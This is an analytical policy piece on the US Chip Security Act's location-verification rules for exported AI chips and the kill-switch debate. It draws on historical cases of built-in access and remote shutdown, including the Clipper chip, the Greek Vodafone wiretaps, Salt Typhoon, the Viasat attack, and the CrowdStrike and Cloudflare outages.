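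On-site inspections have a different weakness, because a replica can fool an inspector. In the Super Micro case, as Avellar and Grunewald recount, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out non-working replicas of servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from the local law firm. Using both methods makes each kind of fraud harder, since a replica can't sign a challenge and an inspector will find the chip missing if someone is signing with a copied key.

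Neither method shows who is using a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington group that opposes the Act, points out that a chip in Singapore could be part of Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud or belong to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. Avellar and Grunewald treat checks on customers as a separate task.

### Accuracy in practice

Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. Transformer reports a demonstration that used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, as landmarks, which suggests that a working system might not need many servers of its own. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* also mentions working H100 prototypes and says that timing can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). But neither gives a measured error from an H100 test, so the 50-mile figure may be an estimate of what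 the method can do.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports localising two other Nvidia chips, a recent B200 to 79 km (49 miles) and a much older V100 to 298 km (185 miles). The gap arose because the B200 had many landmarks near it, while the nearest usable one for the V100 was farther away. The chips' age was not the reason. The researchers recognised each chip by a physical fingerprint instead of a secret key, because some rented GPUs don't give customers access to the key. The timing works the same way with either method, so 50 miles seems achievable where landmarks are close together but optimistic elsewhere.

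Scher and Thiergart expected this kind of tracking to take two to four years and to be relatively imprecise, whereas Avellar and Grunewald include it among measures that could be ready in about one year. A version is already in use in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, which covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Customers install the software on their own servers, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that it estimates location from network delays and operating data from the GPU. Each GPU signs the data with a certificate that Nvidia installs during manufacture, according to the Vietnamese business site CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*.

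The Chinese-language World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* stresses that Fleet Intelligence is neither a GPS unit inside the chip nor a remote off switch. The tool is the best evidence that a company can check locations on a large scale without a shutdown function. It is much weaker evidence that the checks are accurate or hard to cheat, because the 100,000 figure is the number of GPUs covered, not the number located correctly.

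### What the Chip Security Act requires

The bill that critics first attacked was stricter than the one now before Congress. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The Secretary also had to assess within a year what further mechanisms, if any, to add. The assessment had to cover "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip is computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the Secretary judged any mechanism appropriate, the department had to require it on exported chips within two years of the assessment. The House version had the same provisions, except that it gave the Defense Secretary no part in the assessment.

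Switching a chip off is one way to modify its functionality, so under this text the department could have required a kill switch after a study, without another vote in Congress.

The House Rules Committee draft of July 2025 removed both disputed study topics and added a clause about kill switches. By the time the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up its substitute text in March 2026, supporters were using the clause to promote the bill. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a lobbying note from the day before the vote, lists a "rule of construction" that protects the functionality of chips. In June, Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the House bill, proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill. His proposal, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), uses similar language. It says that nothing in the section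 "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area.

The same list of exclusions covers location checks that need physical changes to hardware, and any mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. It also exempts chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. This last exemption covers most of the scanners, cars and casino machines on Nvidia's 2025 list.

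Huizenga had circulated an earlier discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), in August 2025. The three texts differ on the points that matter to the dispute:

| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of ways to modify a chip's functionality | Yes | No | No |
| Study of "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
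| What happens after the study | Secretary must require mechanisms judged appropriate | Secretary must require any enhancements identified | Secretary may require enhancements judged appropriate |
| Clause on kill switches and geofencing | No | Yes | Yes |

### Is there still a path to a kill switch?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, arguing from the bill as introduced, concluded that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch on their products. It thought officials might well choose a kill switch because two think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, had recently proposed controls inside chips, including licences that users would have to renew. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but both claims go further than the text.

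The opponents treated a requirement to study further mechanisms as a requirement to adopt them. The Secretary could have found that none was appropriate, and the study had to consider whether each method might introduce new vulnerabilities. The opponents were still right that the first version could have led to a kill switch. Their argument is much weaker against the later versions, which no longer mention modifying functionality.

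The new clause rules out reading the Act as an instruction to the Secretary to require a kill switch. The Action Fund is wrong to call it a ban, because it does not forbid the Secretary to require one under another law or stop a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily. A separate line in the June amendment also preserves the Commerce Department's other enforcement powers under export-control law.

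The catch-all study topic also remains, so officials must still examine "any other method" the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and a kill switch would prevent it. Under the August draft, the Secretary "must" impose whatever enhancements the study identified, so requiring a kill switch would have meant following a direction from Congress, which the clause excludes. Under the June text, the Secretary "may" impose them, and a clause about what the Act *directs* does not, read literally, remove that permission.

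A court might well reject such a literal reading. By naming kill switches, Congress would have signalled that it didn't want this law used to impose them, and under the June text the Secretary must also prioritize reducing cybersecurity risk when developing enhancements. An official who relied on the gap would risk a lawsuit from Nvidia. But none of these drafts states that the Secretary "may not require" a kill switch, which the sponsors could add if they want a prohibition. As of 4 December, negotiators had not yet released the final text.

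The opponents also have a political argument that doesn't depend on the wording. A location check leaves a smuggled chip working. American officials can punish the exporter or refuse the next licence, but they can't retrieve the hardware from a Chinese data centre. If the checks show that smuggling continues, lawmakers who want to do more than detect it will have a reason to return to a start-up block like Bill Foster's. Much of the equipment for geofencing would already be in place, because a chip that stops working outside an approved area needs a trustworthy way to establish its location. Congress would still have to add the shutdown function, and engineers would have to build one that worked.

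### What hackers could attack without a shutdown function

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also argues that location checks would create vulnerabilities. It says hackers who found a flaw could learn where sensitive government and military chips are, or use the checking mechanism as an entry point to disable them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds that the checks would need only a software update and would use channels Nvidia already operates to confirm a chip's identity. It says the checks could not read a customer's computations or change a chip's performance.

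The Action Fund describes software that works as intended. If a program only signs challenges, an intruder who takes control of it has no shutdown command to send. But a programming error could give an intruder more access than the designers intended, and adding software to every exported chip or its server gives intruders more code to search for errors. The amendment's drafters seem to accept some of this risk. The July 2025 clause excluded any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, while later wording excluded only those that would "meaningfully" undermine it.

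An attacker who stole a chip's identity key could only falsify reports about that chip. Stealing the key that Nvidia uses to approve firmware would be more dangerous, because a malicious update signed with it could stop the hardware. That danger exists without the Act, but the Act could increase it by making another update necessary on chips all over the world. Fixing a bad update may also be difficult. The H100 has some protection against "roll-back", in which an attacker reinstalls an old version to bring back a flaw that the maker has repaired, but Scher and Thiergart judge that this protection is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be needed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law likewise worries that older chips would keep their vulnerabilities after the rules changed.

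The landmark servers are another target. Someone who controlled a landmark could report a short delay for a smuggled chip, or long delays for chips that had not been smuggled. Flooding the landmarks with traffic would be simpler and would leave every chip unverified until the servers recovered. Under the June amendment, the Commerce Department could require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden country, after a reasonable time for repairs. A long outage could overwhelm the department's small enforcement bureau with false alarms, which smugglers might welcome. The chips would keep working during the outage, whereas geofencing that failed closed would shut them down.

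The location data would also be worth stealing. The Action Fund says that companies would keep the data and notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The sponsors may expect the system to run that way, but each version of the bill from May 2025 to June 2026 lets the Secretary keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and demand the information needed to maintain it. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every Fleet Intelligence customer, but World Journal reports that the software sends what it collects to a cloud platform that Nvidia manages.

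The alternatives to timing, which the bill's drafters added to give companies more flexibility, could make such a record more revealing. A timed reply places a chip within about 50 miles at best, whereas an on-site audit gives a street address. The June text would exempt chips in the United States, which partly addresses concerns about American military systems, but it would still cover chips in allied countries. A spy who copied the record could not use it to shut down those countries' AI hardware, but would learn where it is kept, who uses it, and therefore which buildings to attack.

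## What happened when governments required built-in access to communications?

Critics of kill switches most often cite the history of wiretapping. Since the 1990s, governments have pressed or required companies to give police a built-in way to listen to private communications. Like a kill switch, a wiretap is controlled by someone other than the user. The best-known American attempt, the Clipper chip, had a flaw that helped users hide from the police but did not help outsiders spy on them. But in 2004 outsiders took over the wiretapping function of a Greek mobile network, and hackers linked to China later reached systems that American carriers use to carry out wiretap orders.

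### How the Clipper chip gave the police access

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on ordinary telephones. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency hurriedly designed an encryption chip with built-in access. AT&T agreed to use the chip, and the government agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

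Nobody had to use the Clipper chip, which the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) introduced as a "voluntary program". But the government regulated encryption exports under the same laws as weapons exports, and a company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad was much more likely to get a licence if it used the chip.

Clipper relied on key escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds a copy of a user's key. It worked like this:

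1. Each chip received a secret "unit key" during manufacture. Two separate agencies each stored half of it.
2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on an 80-bit session key, which encrypted that call only.
3. The sender's chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its unit key. It put this copy into a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, together with the chip's 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum. It then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all the chips and sent it with the call.
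4. Police who had recorded the call used the family key to open the field and read the serial number. With legal authorisation, they obtained both halves of the unit key, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

The White House (1994) chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury to hold the keys. Under this simple form of threshold authorisation, both agencies had to cooperate, so a corrupt official at one could not obtain a unit key alone.

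### The flaw Matt Blaze found

A user could have escaped surveillance by leaving out the access field, so the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid one. But the chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the field contained the right session key. It could test only the checksum, a short number calculated from the session key and other data.

Blaze (1994) showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that this test was too weak. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could try random strings on their own chip until it accepted one, then send that string in place of the real field. The receiving chip would accept it too, but police who opened it would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key.

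On Blaze's prototype card, each attempt took about 38 milliseconds and the average search took about 42 minutes. That is too long to wait for a phone call to start but tolerable for an email or a stored file. Using 60 cards together would have cut the time to under 45 seconds.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that Blaze's attack did not weaken users' privacy, as Blaze had written. NIST added that the designers had known and accepted that a determined user could defeat the access feature. The flaw resembles a blocked AI shutdown, because the control failed against the people it was meant for. It is poor evidence that attackers could trigger a kill switch, although Nvidia cited Clipper's flaws in 2025 when it warned about hackers.

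The stored keys are better evidence for Nvidia's argument. In 2011 Blaze described the growing database of keys as a very attractive target for eavesdroppers. But AT&T was the only company to make a full product with Clipper, which fell out of use without a serious test of how well the agencies would guard the keys.

A 32-bit checksum would have made the search impractical, raising the average time on Blaze's card to about five years, but the designers would have had to find room for the extra bits. Blaze also considered having each chip destroy itself after rejecting a limited number of false fields. He warned that this measure, meant to stop users from evading the police, would let anyone able to inject noise into a user's line disable the device.

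Clipper also had flaws unrelated to the checksum's length. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* (1995), Frankel and Yung experimented with two Clipper chips and found that one would accept an access field made by the other. Two criminals could therefore reuse a field from an earlier call with an honest person. Police who intercepted the criminals would read the serial number of the honest person's chip and ask the escrow agencies for that person's key. The attack required some control over the session key, which was difficult with some methods of agreeing on one. Even so, it is the closest that research on Clipper came to malicious triggering, because the criminals could have deceived the officials who held the keys without needing to steal any.

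### Wiretaps on the Greek government

In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, intruders began tapping the mobile phones of about 100 Vodafone Greece customers. These included the prime minister, Costas Karamanlis, and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the operation from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. The tapping lasted about seven months, until March 2005. It was discovered only because a switch, one of the computers that connect calls, failed to deliver some text messages, and Vodafone asked the manufacturer, Ericsson, to find out why.

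Ericsson's wiretapping system had two parts. Software in the switch copied calls and sent them to the police. A separate management program recorded each request so that an auditor could compare the active taps with the warrants. An upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying software at Vodafone, but the company had not bought the management program.

The intruders altered 29 blocks of the switch's code so that it started taps directly and sent the copied calls to phones they controlled. They also changed the command that listed active programs so that it omitted theirs. They could do this while the network was running because Ericsson had designed the switches to accept updates without a restart.

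The intruders never used the management program, so stronger passwords on it would not have helped. Similarly, an attacker who can alter a chip's firmware may not need the keys that authorise a shutdown.

In 2007, Prevelakis and Spinellis still had not established who was responsible, or whether the intruders had broken in from outside or had help from an insider. Vodafone had made the investigation harder by removing the rogue software at once, which alerted the intruders, and by losing access logs in a later upgrade. The Greek communications-security authority fined the company €76 million.

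Spinellis writes that Blaze and another security researcher, Steven Bellovin, took the case as evidence that built-in wiretapping invites abuse. In his blog post *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), Bellovin also stresses the value of logs, including those companies keep for reasons other than security.

The case is less informative about mandates. A Greek decree specifying procedures for lawful interception took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the rogue software removed. The intruders had exploited a function that Ericsson included in its standard upgrade, whether or not Vodafone wanted it. Ericsson may have developed the function to satisfy laws in other countries. If so, those laws created a risk in Greece as well. A kill switch required in American chips could spread the same way if Nvidia sold one design worldwide.

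### Salt Typhoon

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American carriers to design their networks so that the authorities can carry out court-ordered surveillance.

In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers affiliated with China, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics. They had also copied information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. The Chinese embassy in Washington has dismissed allegations of Chinese hacking as "unfounded speculation", according to Livemint's *China-linked hackers breached email systems used by US congressional staff, report says*.

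The known scale of the campaign has grown since then. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) describes a two-year campaign that breached at least nine US telecommunications companies, including their systems for handling wiretap requests. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the victims included Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and that the hackers targeted Donald Trump's phone while he was a presidential candidate. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* cites a later FBI advisory that reported victims in more than 80 countries.

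How the hackers got in matters for the analogy. EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, claims that they exploited the system that CALEA required. The FBI and CISA announced what the hackers had copied but not how they had entered. The most detailed account, Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*, is a secondary source. It describes hackers entering through an old flaw in Cisco network equipment and with stolen login details, then moving to other systems, including some used for court-authorised surveillance. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, an old telephone protocol with known weaknesses, although one official said they had used it for early reconnaissance.

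If these accounts are right, the wiretap mandate gave the hackers more to steal once they were inside, but it did not let them in. Records of wiretap requests could show China which of its agents the United States had identified. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) explains that CALEA covers court orders for surveillance of foreign agents, but the official it quotes would not specify which intelligence-surveillance systems the hackers had reached. None of these accounts describes the hackers using the wiretap systems to start taps of their own, as the intruders in Greece did.

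In August 2026 a bipartisan House report found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and network links in the United States despite federal efforts to remove them. The report connects their continued presence with Salt Typhoon, according to *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026). One of the networks appeared in routes to the hackers' servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This may help explain how the hackers' traffic travelled, but it does not show that they entered through a wiretap system.

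Gallagher reports that a study commissioned by CISA warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the phone networks, and that the agency kept the study secret for four years. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose cybersecurity standards on phone companies and prevent the hacks. Standards might not have stopped such a capable attacker. But if Wyden is right that such standards were missing, Congress had required carriers to provide access for three decades without properly requiring them to secure it.

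### The argument of *Keys Under Doormats*

By 2015 law-enforcement agencies were again asking for guaranteed access to encrypted data. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Ross Anderson and colleagues (2015) argued that no system for providing such access could be made acceptably safe with the methods then available. The group also included Blaze, Bellovin and Schneier. Anderson had warned about remote switches in smart meters five years earlier.

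"Keys Under Doormats", a 2015 paper, argued that guaranteed access would reverse good security practice. Many systems delete each session key after use, so a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages. Guaranteed access would require a company or government agency to keep a key that could still unlock them, making it a target for criminals and foreign intelligence services that wanted the same messages.

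Abelson and colleagues also argued that the access system would make software more complex. Each new feature can interact with all the others, and engineers would have to add this one to millions of apps and services. ESJ's *Experts Say Government Surveillance Backdoors Actually Make Things Worse* (2015) quotes their warning that the resulting flaws would be unanticipated and hard to detect. An access feature is also hard to test openly because investigators want to keep their methods secret.

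A shorter version of *Keys Under Doormats*, by Neumann and his co-authors, recalled that governments had abandoned similar demands in the 1990s and that law enforcement had found other ways to obtain far more data. Blaze made a similar point in 2011, when the latest official figures showed that encryption had not prevented investigators from obtaining evidence in any of 3,194 wiretaps. Encryption has become much more widespread since then, so the figure is out of date, but it shows that officials had overestimated the immediate harm of doing without Clipper.

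The paper argues from engineering experience and does not estimate how often attackers would succeed. It deals with access to data, so its conclusions need some adjustment before they apply to shutdown.

### Interception compared with shutdown

A wiretap breaches confidentiality, while a malicious shutdown breaches availability by cutting people off from a service they need. A spy usually has to stay hidden for the tap to remain useful, as the intruders in Greece did for seven months. Hospital staff would notice a shutdown of their AI service almost at once, even if they first mistook it for a fault. The operator could then start repairs and change the keys, so the attacker might be able to use the switch only once.

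This makes a shutdown function less useful for everyday espionage, and it means the long record of secret wiretapping can't show how often attackers would use a kill switch. But a state might quietly steal access and save it for a war. Livemint reports that US agencies accused another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, of penetrating energy, transport and communications networks in ways that China could exploit in a conflict. This kind of intrusion would be as hard to notice as a wiretap until the attacker used the switch.

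Misusing a kill switch would also do different damage from misusing built-in access to communications. Intercepted conversations can't be made secret again, whereas an operator can usually restart a service. But a patient may die during the outage, and a single shutdown could affect millions of people who would never interest a spy.

The warning about stored keys also applies to AI kill switches, though their keys could be easier to protect. Clipper needed a database that grew with every device sold, and investigators would have consulted it regularly. A kill switch could use a few signing keys that officials keep offline and rarely use, while the machines hold only public keys. A thief would have fewer places to look and fewer chances to steal a key while it was in use, but might gain far more from stealing one. Requiring chips to renew their licences regularly would remove part of this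 advantage, because someone would have to keep using the keys to sign them.

Designers can add a kill switch without weakening the encryption that protects users' data, because a shutdown order doesn't require anyone to read that data. The argument about deleting old session keys therefore doesn't apply. The argument about complexity does, and the Greek case illustrates it best, because the intruders combined an unused wiretapping function with a legitimate update system. Salt Typhoon also raises a concern about records, since a government that can order shutdowns will probably keep lists of the systems it can stop and the people who can approve an order. A hostile state would want those lists even if it never sent a shutdown command.

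Clipper's flaw is most relevant to sabotage that blocks a shutdown, which can stay hidden as a wiretap can. Police would have discovered a false access field only when they tried to decrypt a call, and an operator likewise may not learn that someone has disabled a kill switch until an emergency. Regular tests would reveal the sabotage sooner, but a realistic test has to stop a machine that somebody may be using.

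## Have remote shutdown functions been abused before?

Yes, but the clearest case involved only about 100 cars. In 2010 police in Austin, Texas, arrested a dismissed car-dealership employee for using a repossession system to stop customers' cars from starting. The larger disruptions came through channels meant for managing or updating equipment. Attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in 2022, and in 2024 a security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers by mistake. Smartphones are the main counterexample. California has required a kill switch in them since 2015, and nobody is publicly known to have used it to disable phones in bulk.

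### A dismissed employee and a repossession system

The Texas Auto Center dealership fitted cars with GPS devices that could stop the cars from starting if buyers fell behind on payments. Staff could also sound the horn remotely to help repossession agents find hidden cars. Carlton (2010), in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*, reported that a 20-year-old man the dealership had dismissed allegedly used these functions on more than 100 cars. Some owners missed work and lost pay, and some had to call tow trucks.

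The dealership had closed the man's account when it laid him off. Police said he logged in with a former colleague's password. According to a Wired report quoted in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010), he first searched for customers by name, then found a list of all 1,100 customers whose cars had the device and began working through it alphabetically.

In mid-February employees noticed strange changes to their records, one of which listed the dead rapper Tupac Shakur as the buyer of a 2009 car. When customers began to call, the dealership thought the cars had mechanical faults. The attack ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010). Police traced the intrusion to the former employee's computer and arrested him on 17 March. These accounts date from the arrest and rely largely on the police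 and the dealership, so they describe an accusation rather than a conviction.

If the police were right, the man needed only a valid password to operate the immobilisers. A daily limit would have contained the damage. A dealership rarely needs to repossess more than a few cars at once, so the system could have required a manager's approval to disable more than, say, ten a day. An AI kill switch could have the same kind of limit on suspending individual customers, but not on emergencies in which the operator has to stop a model everywhere.

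### An attack on satellite modems

Viasat, an American satellite company, lost part of its European broadband service to an attack on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Britain, the European Union and the United States attributed the attack to Russia, according to BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes two attacks at about the same time. Shortly after 03:00 UTC, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. While engineers were trying to force those modems offline, a second attack disabled modems across much of Europe. It worked like this:

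1. The intruders exploited a wrongly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets people connect to a private network from outside. This got them into the part of the network that Viasat's partner used for management.
2. From there they moved to the segment that operators used to control the network.
3. They sent legitimate management commands to a large number of home modems at once.
4. The commands overwrote essential data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer join the network.

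Most of the losses came within about 45 minutes, starting at 04:15. The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The damage stayed within one section of the network, which served home users and was run for Viasat by a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat. It did not affect Viasat's government customers or its other networks. This is some evidence that separate management systems limit what a single break-in can do.

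The intruders did not need a kill switch. Viasat found no sign that they had altered the modems' firmware or misused the normal update process. The security company SentinelOne later analysed AcidRain, a program that erases modems and routers, and BTW Media says Viasat confirmed that AcidRain was consistent with the attack. The intruders therefore probably used ordinary management commands to run a destructive program. A real shutdown command might have done less harm, because the operator could have reversed it with a restart command.

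Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours and fully within several days, but many customers waited much longer. Some modems recovered after an update over the satellite link. Others needed a factory reset, and Viasat judged it quicker to send replacements. It had shipped nearly 30,000 to distributors by 30 March, almost five weeks after the attack, and was still supplying more. It also had to defend the network throughout this period. *Defending KA-SAT*, the description of the company's DEF CON talk, mentions further attacks that continued "for many weeks".

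This case is the best evidence that a hostile state would use such access for sabotage and time the attack to coincide with a war. It is weaker evidence against a mandate, because the intruders used a management network that Viasat would have needed even without one.

### Two accidents

CrowdStrike sells security software that many large organisations run on their Windows computers. Part of it operates in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends this software files describing new kinds of attack to look for. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed the computers that received it.

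CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the file format, which provided for 21 pieces of information about each event, and the software, which supplied only 20. Nobody had noticed because every earlier file accepted any value in the twenty-first field, so the software never needed to read it. The new file required a specific value there. The software looked for a twenty-first item, read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

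CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had still affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that ran critical services.

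Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed, and Microsoft had to publish instructions for fixing them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the update. These percentages are relative to the number of sensors online before the update and include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in service on those dates may have been lower.

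Before the outage, CrowdStrike tried new versions of its main program on its own computers first, then gave them to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It skipped these safeguards for the files describing new attacks because they were supposed to arrive quickly. After the outage, the company began releasing those files in stages too and gave customers more control over when to install them.

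Sending AI shutdown orders in stages would have the same drawback as a waiting period. Designers could still release updates to the kill switch's own software in stages, since updates are rarely as urgent as shutdown orders.

The second accident began with a function that its operator, Cloudflare, called a kill switch. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). They began gradually rolling out a change that let their filter inspect larger requests. An internal testing tool could not handle the new size, so they turned it off.

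Cloudflare's engineers used a "killswitch" that disables a filtering rule when it causes trouble. It relied on a configuration system that sends changes to all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. The killswitch correctly skipped the rule, but a later part of the program produced an error when it couldn't find the rule's results. Affected websites then showed visitors an error message instead of their pages. The outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted about 25 minutes. Engineers fixed it by reversing the change.

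The faulty code had been there for years. Cloudflare had used the killswitch several times before and followed its written procedure this time, but had never applied the switch to this type of rule. An AI operator could make the same mistake if it tested its kill switch on one kind of job and assumed it would work safely on the rest. Abelson and colleagues had warned of such unforeseen interactions in *Keys Under Doormats*.

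Cloudflare had already had an outage lasting about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November. On 19 December it published a plan, "Code Orange: Fail Small", to make its network more resilient to mistakes. The changes it had announced after the December outage included making more of its systems fail open. If a configuration file is corrupt, these systems will return to an earlier working state or let traffic pass without scoring it for danger. This keeps websites online but may let some attacks through, so Cloudflare expects to let customers of some services choose whether to fail open.

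### The off switch in smart meters

The accidents at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare show how quickly a central command can spread. In a 2010 paper on smart meters, Anderson and Fuloria of the University of Cambridge considered what an attacker might do with such a command.

In the worst case that Anderson and Fuloria describe, a country controls tens of millions of meters from one central system. An attacker takes over the system and sends every meter a command to cut off the electricity, then another to replace its cryptographic keys, so the meters no longer accept commands from the energy company. Electricians and householders have to restore the supply by connecting cables across the meters. Some people die from cold, electrocution or the failure of their medical equipment, and replacing the meters takes years.

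The second command makes the attack so damaging. Without it, the company could regain control of its system and turn the meters back on. Similarly, a stopped AI chip is much easier to restore if an attacker can't use the shutdown channel to change its keys.

Anderson and Fuloria thought a hostile state might attempt this during international tension. They also considered terrorists, environmental activists, blackmailers and disgruntled former employees. The alleged attacker in the Texas case, which appeared in court records a few months before they published, was a disgruntled former employee.

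They proposed several defences:

- **Notice.** A meter could warn the household and wait 14 days before moving it to prepayment. An attack that used this function would become obvious before anyone lost power.
- **A local reserve.** The household could press a button to receive another 20 kWh or so after its credit ran out.
- **Backup keys.** The meter's manufacturer could keep a second signing key offline, perhaps in a bank vault, and use it to replace a stolen one.
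- **Shared control.** If a thief stole one energy company's key, another company could take over its meters. To prevent the second company's key from becoming just as dangerous, the meters could require two companies, or a company and the regulator, to approve the transfer.
- **A limit on speed.** The regulator's equipment could normally allow only a few thousand transfers a day.

Each defence has a drawback. Suppose the limit is 4,000 transfers a day. An attacker would need 1,000 days to take over the meters of a company with four million customers, which is ample time to intervene, but a second company trying to rescue those customers would need just as long. Letting the regulator lift the limit in an emergency would avoid this delay, but the attacker would then try to steal the means of lifting it.

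The 14-day notice period also might not cover every off command, because energy companies might want another one for sudden shortages, when two weeks' warning would be useless. An attacker could also avoid off commands by raising the price of electricity enough that prepaid credit ran out almost at once. An AI kill switch would have a similar weakness if its designers guarded only the command labelled "shut down", because an intruder could still cut a customer off by reducing its usage allowance to zero.

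Anderson and Fuloria's most radical suggestion was to raise prices during shortages instead of disconnecting customers compulsorily. In return for a cheaper tariff, customers could agree to let the company raise their price from 15p to 150p per kWh for two hours. Those with batteries would switch to them, and anyone who urgently needed mains electricity could still have it. This would largely remove the need for an off switch that worked without notice, and with it the opportunity for an attacker to use one.

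### What regulators did about the meters

The Netherlands went further and removed the remote off switch from its smart meters. Van Aubel and Poll explain in *Smart metering in the Netherlands* that Dutch grid operators recognised that attackers could use the switch to disconnect households, hospitals or police stations. The operators dropped it when they began the large-scale rollout, which the government had approved in 2014. A firmware update permanently disabled it in meters already installed.

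Some older meters could not accept the update. The grid companies left them in place and reviewed the risk periodically, presumably because replacing them would have cost too much. Van Aubel and Poll could not establish how many there were. A government that later wanted to remove a kill switch from AI chips might have the same problem.

The decision to remove the remote shutdown function still mattered in 2026, when members of the Dutch parliament objected to buying meter parts from Kaifa, a Chinese company. Kaifa is to supply 60% of an expected 7.9 million measuring modules, and a French company the rest. According to the parliamentary record, Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the climate minister, Sophie Hermans, replied that the module has no switch and nobody can turn it off remotely, so the purchase did not threaten the electricity supply. A separate part of the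 meter handles communications, and the grid companies applied stricter rules to its origin. Removing the function therefore reduced what a hostile supplier, as well as a hacker, could do.

Britain kept remote control of the electricity supply in its smart meters and tried to protect it. *Electricity Smart Metering Equipment* (2019), published by the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-security agency, sets requirements for certifying meters and describes secure control of the supply as part of a meter's primary purpose. DCC, the company that operates the national smart-meter network, says it built the network with the agency's guidance and endorsement. DCC has an interest in presenting its network as secure, but no attacker is publicly known to have caused a mass disconnection through British smart meters.

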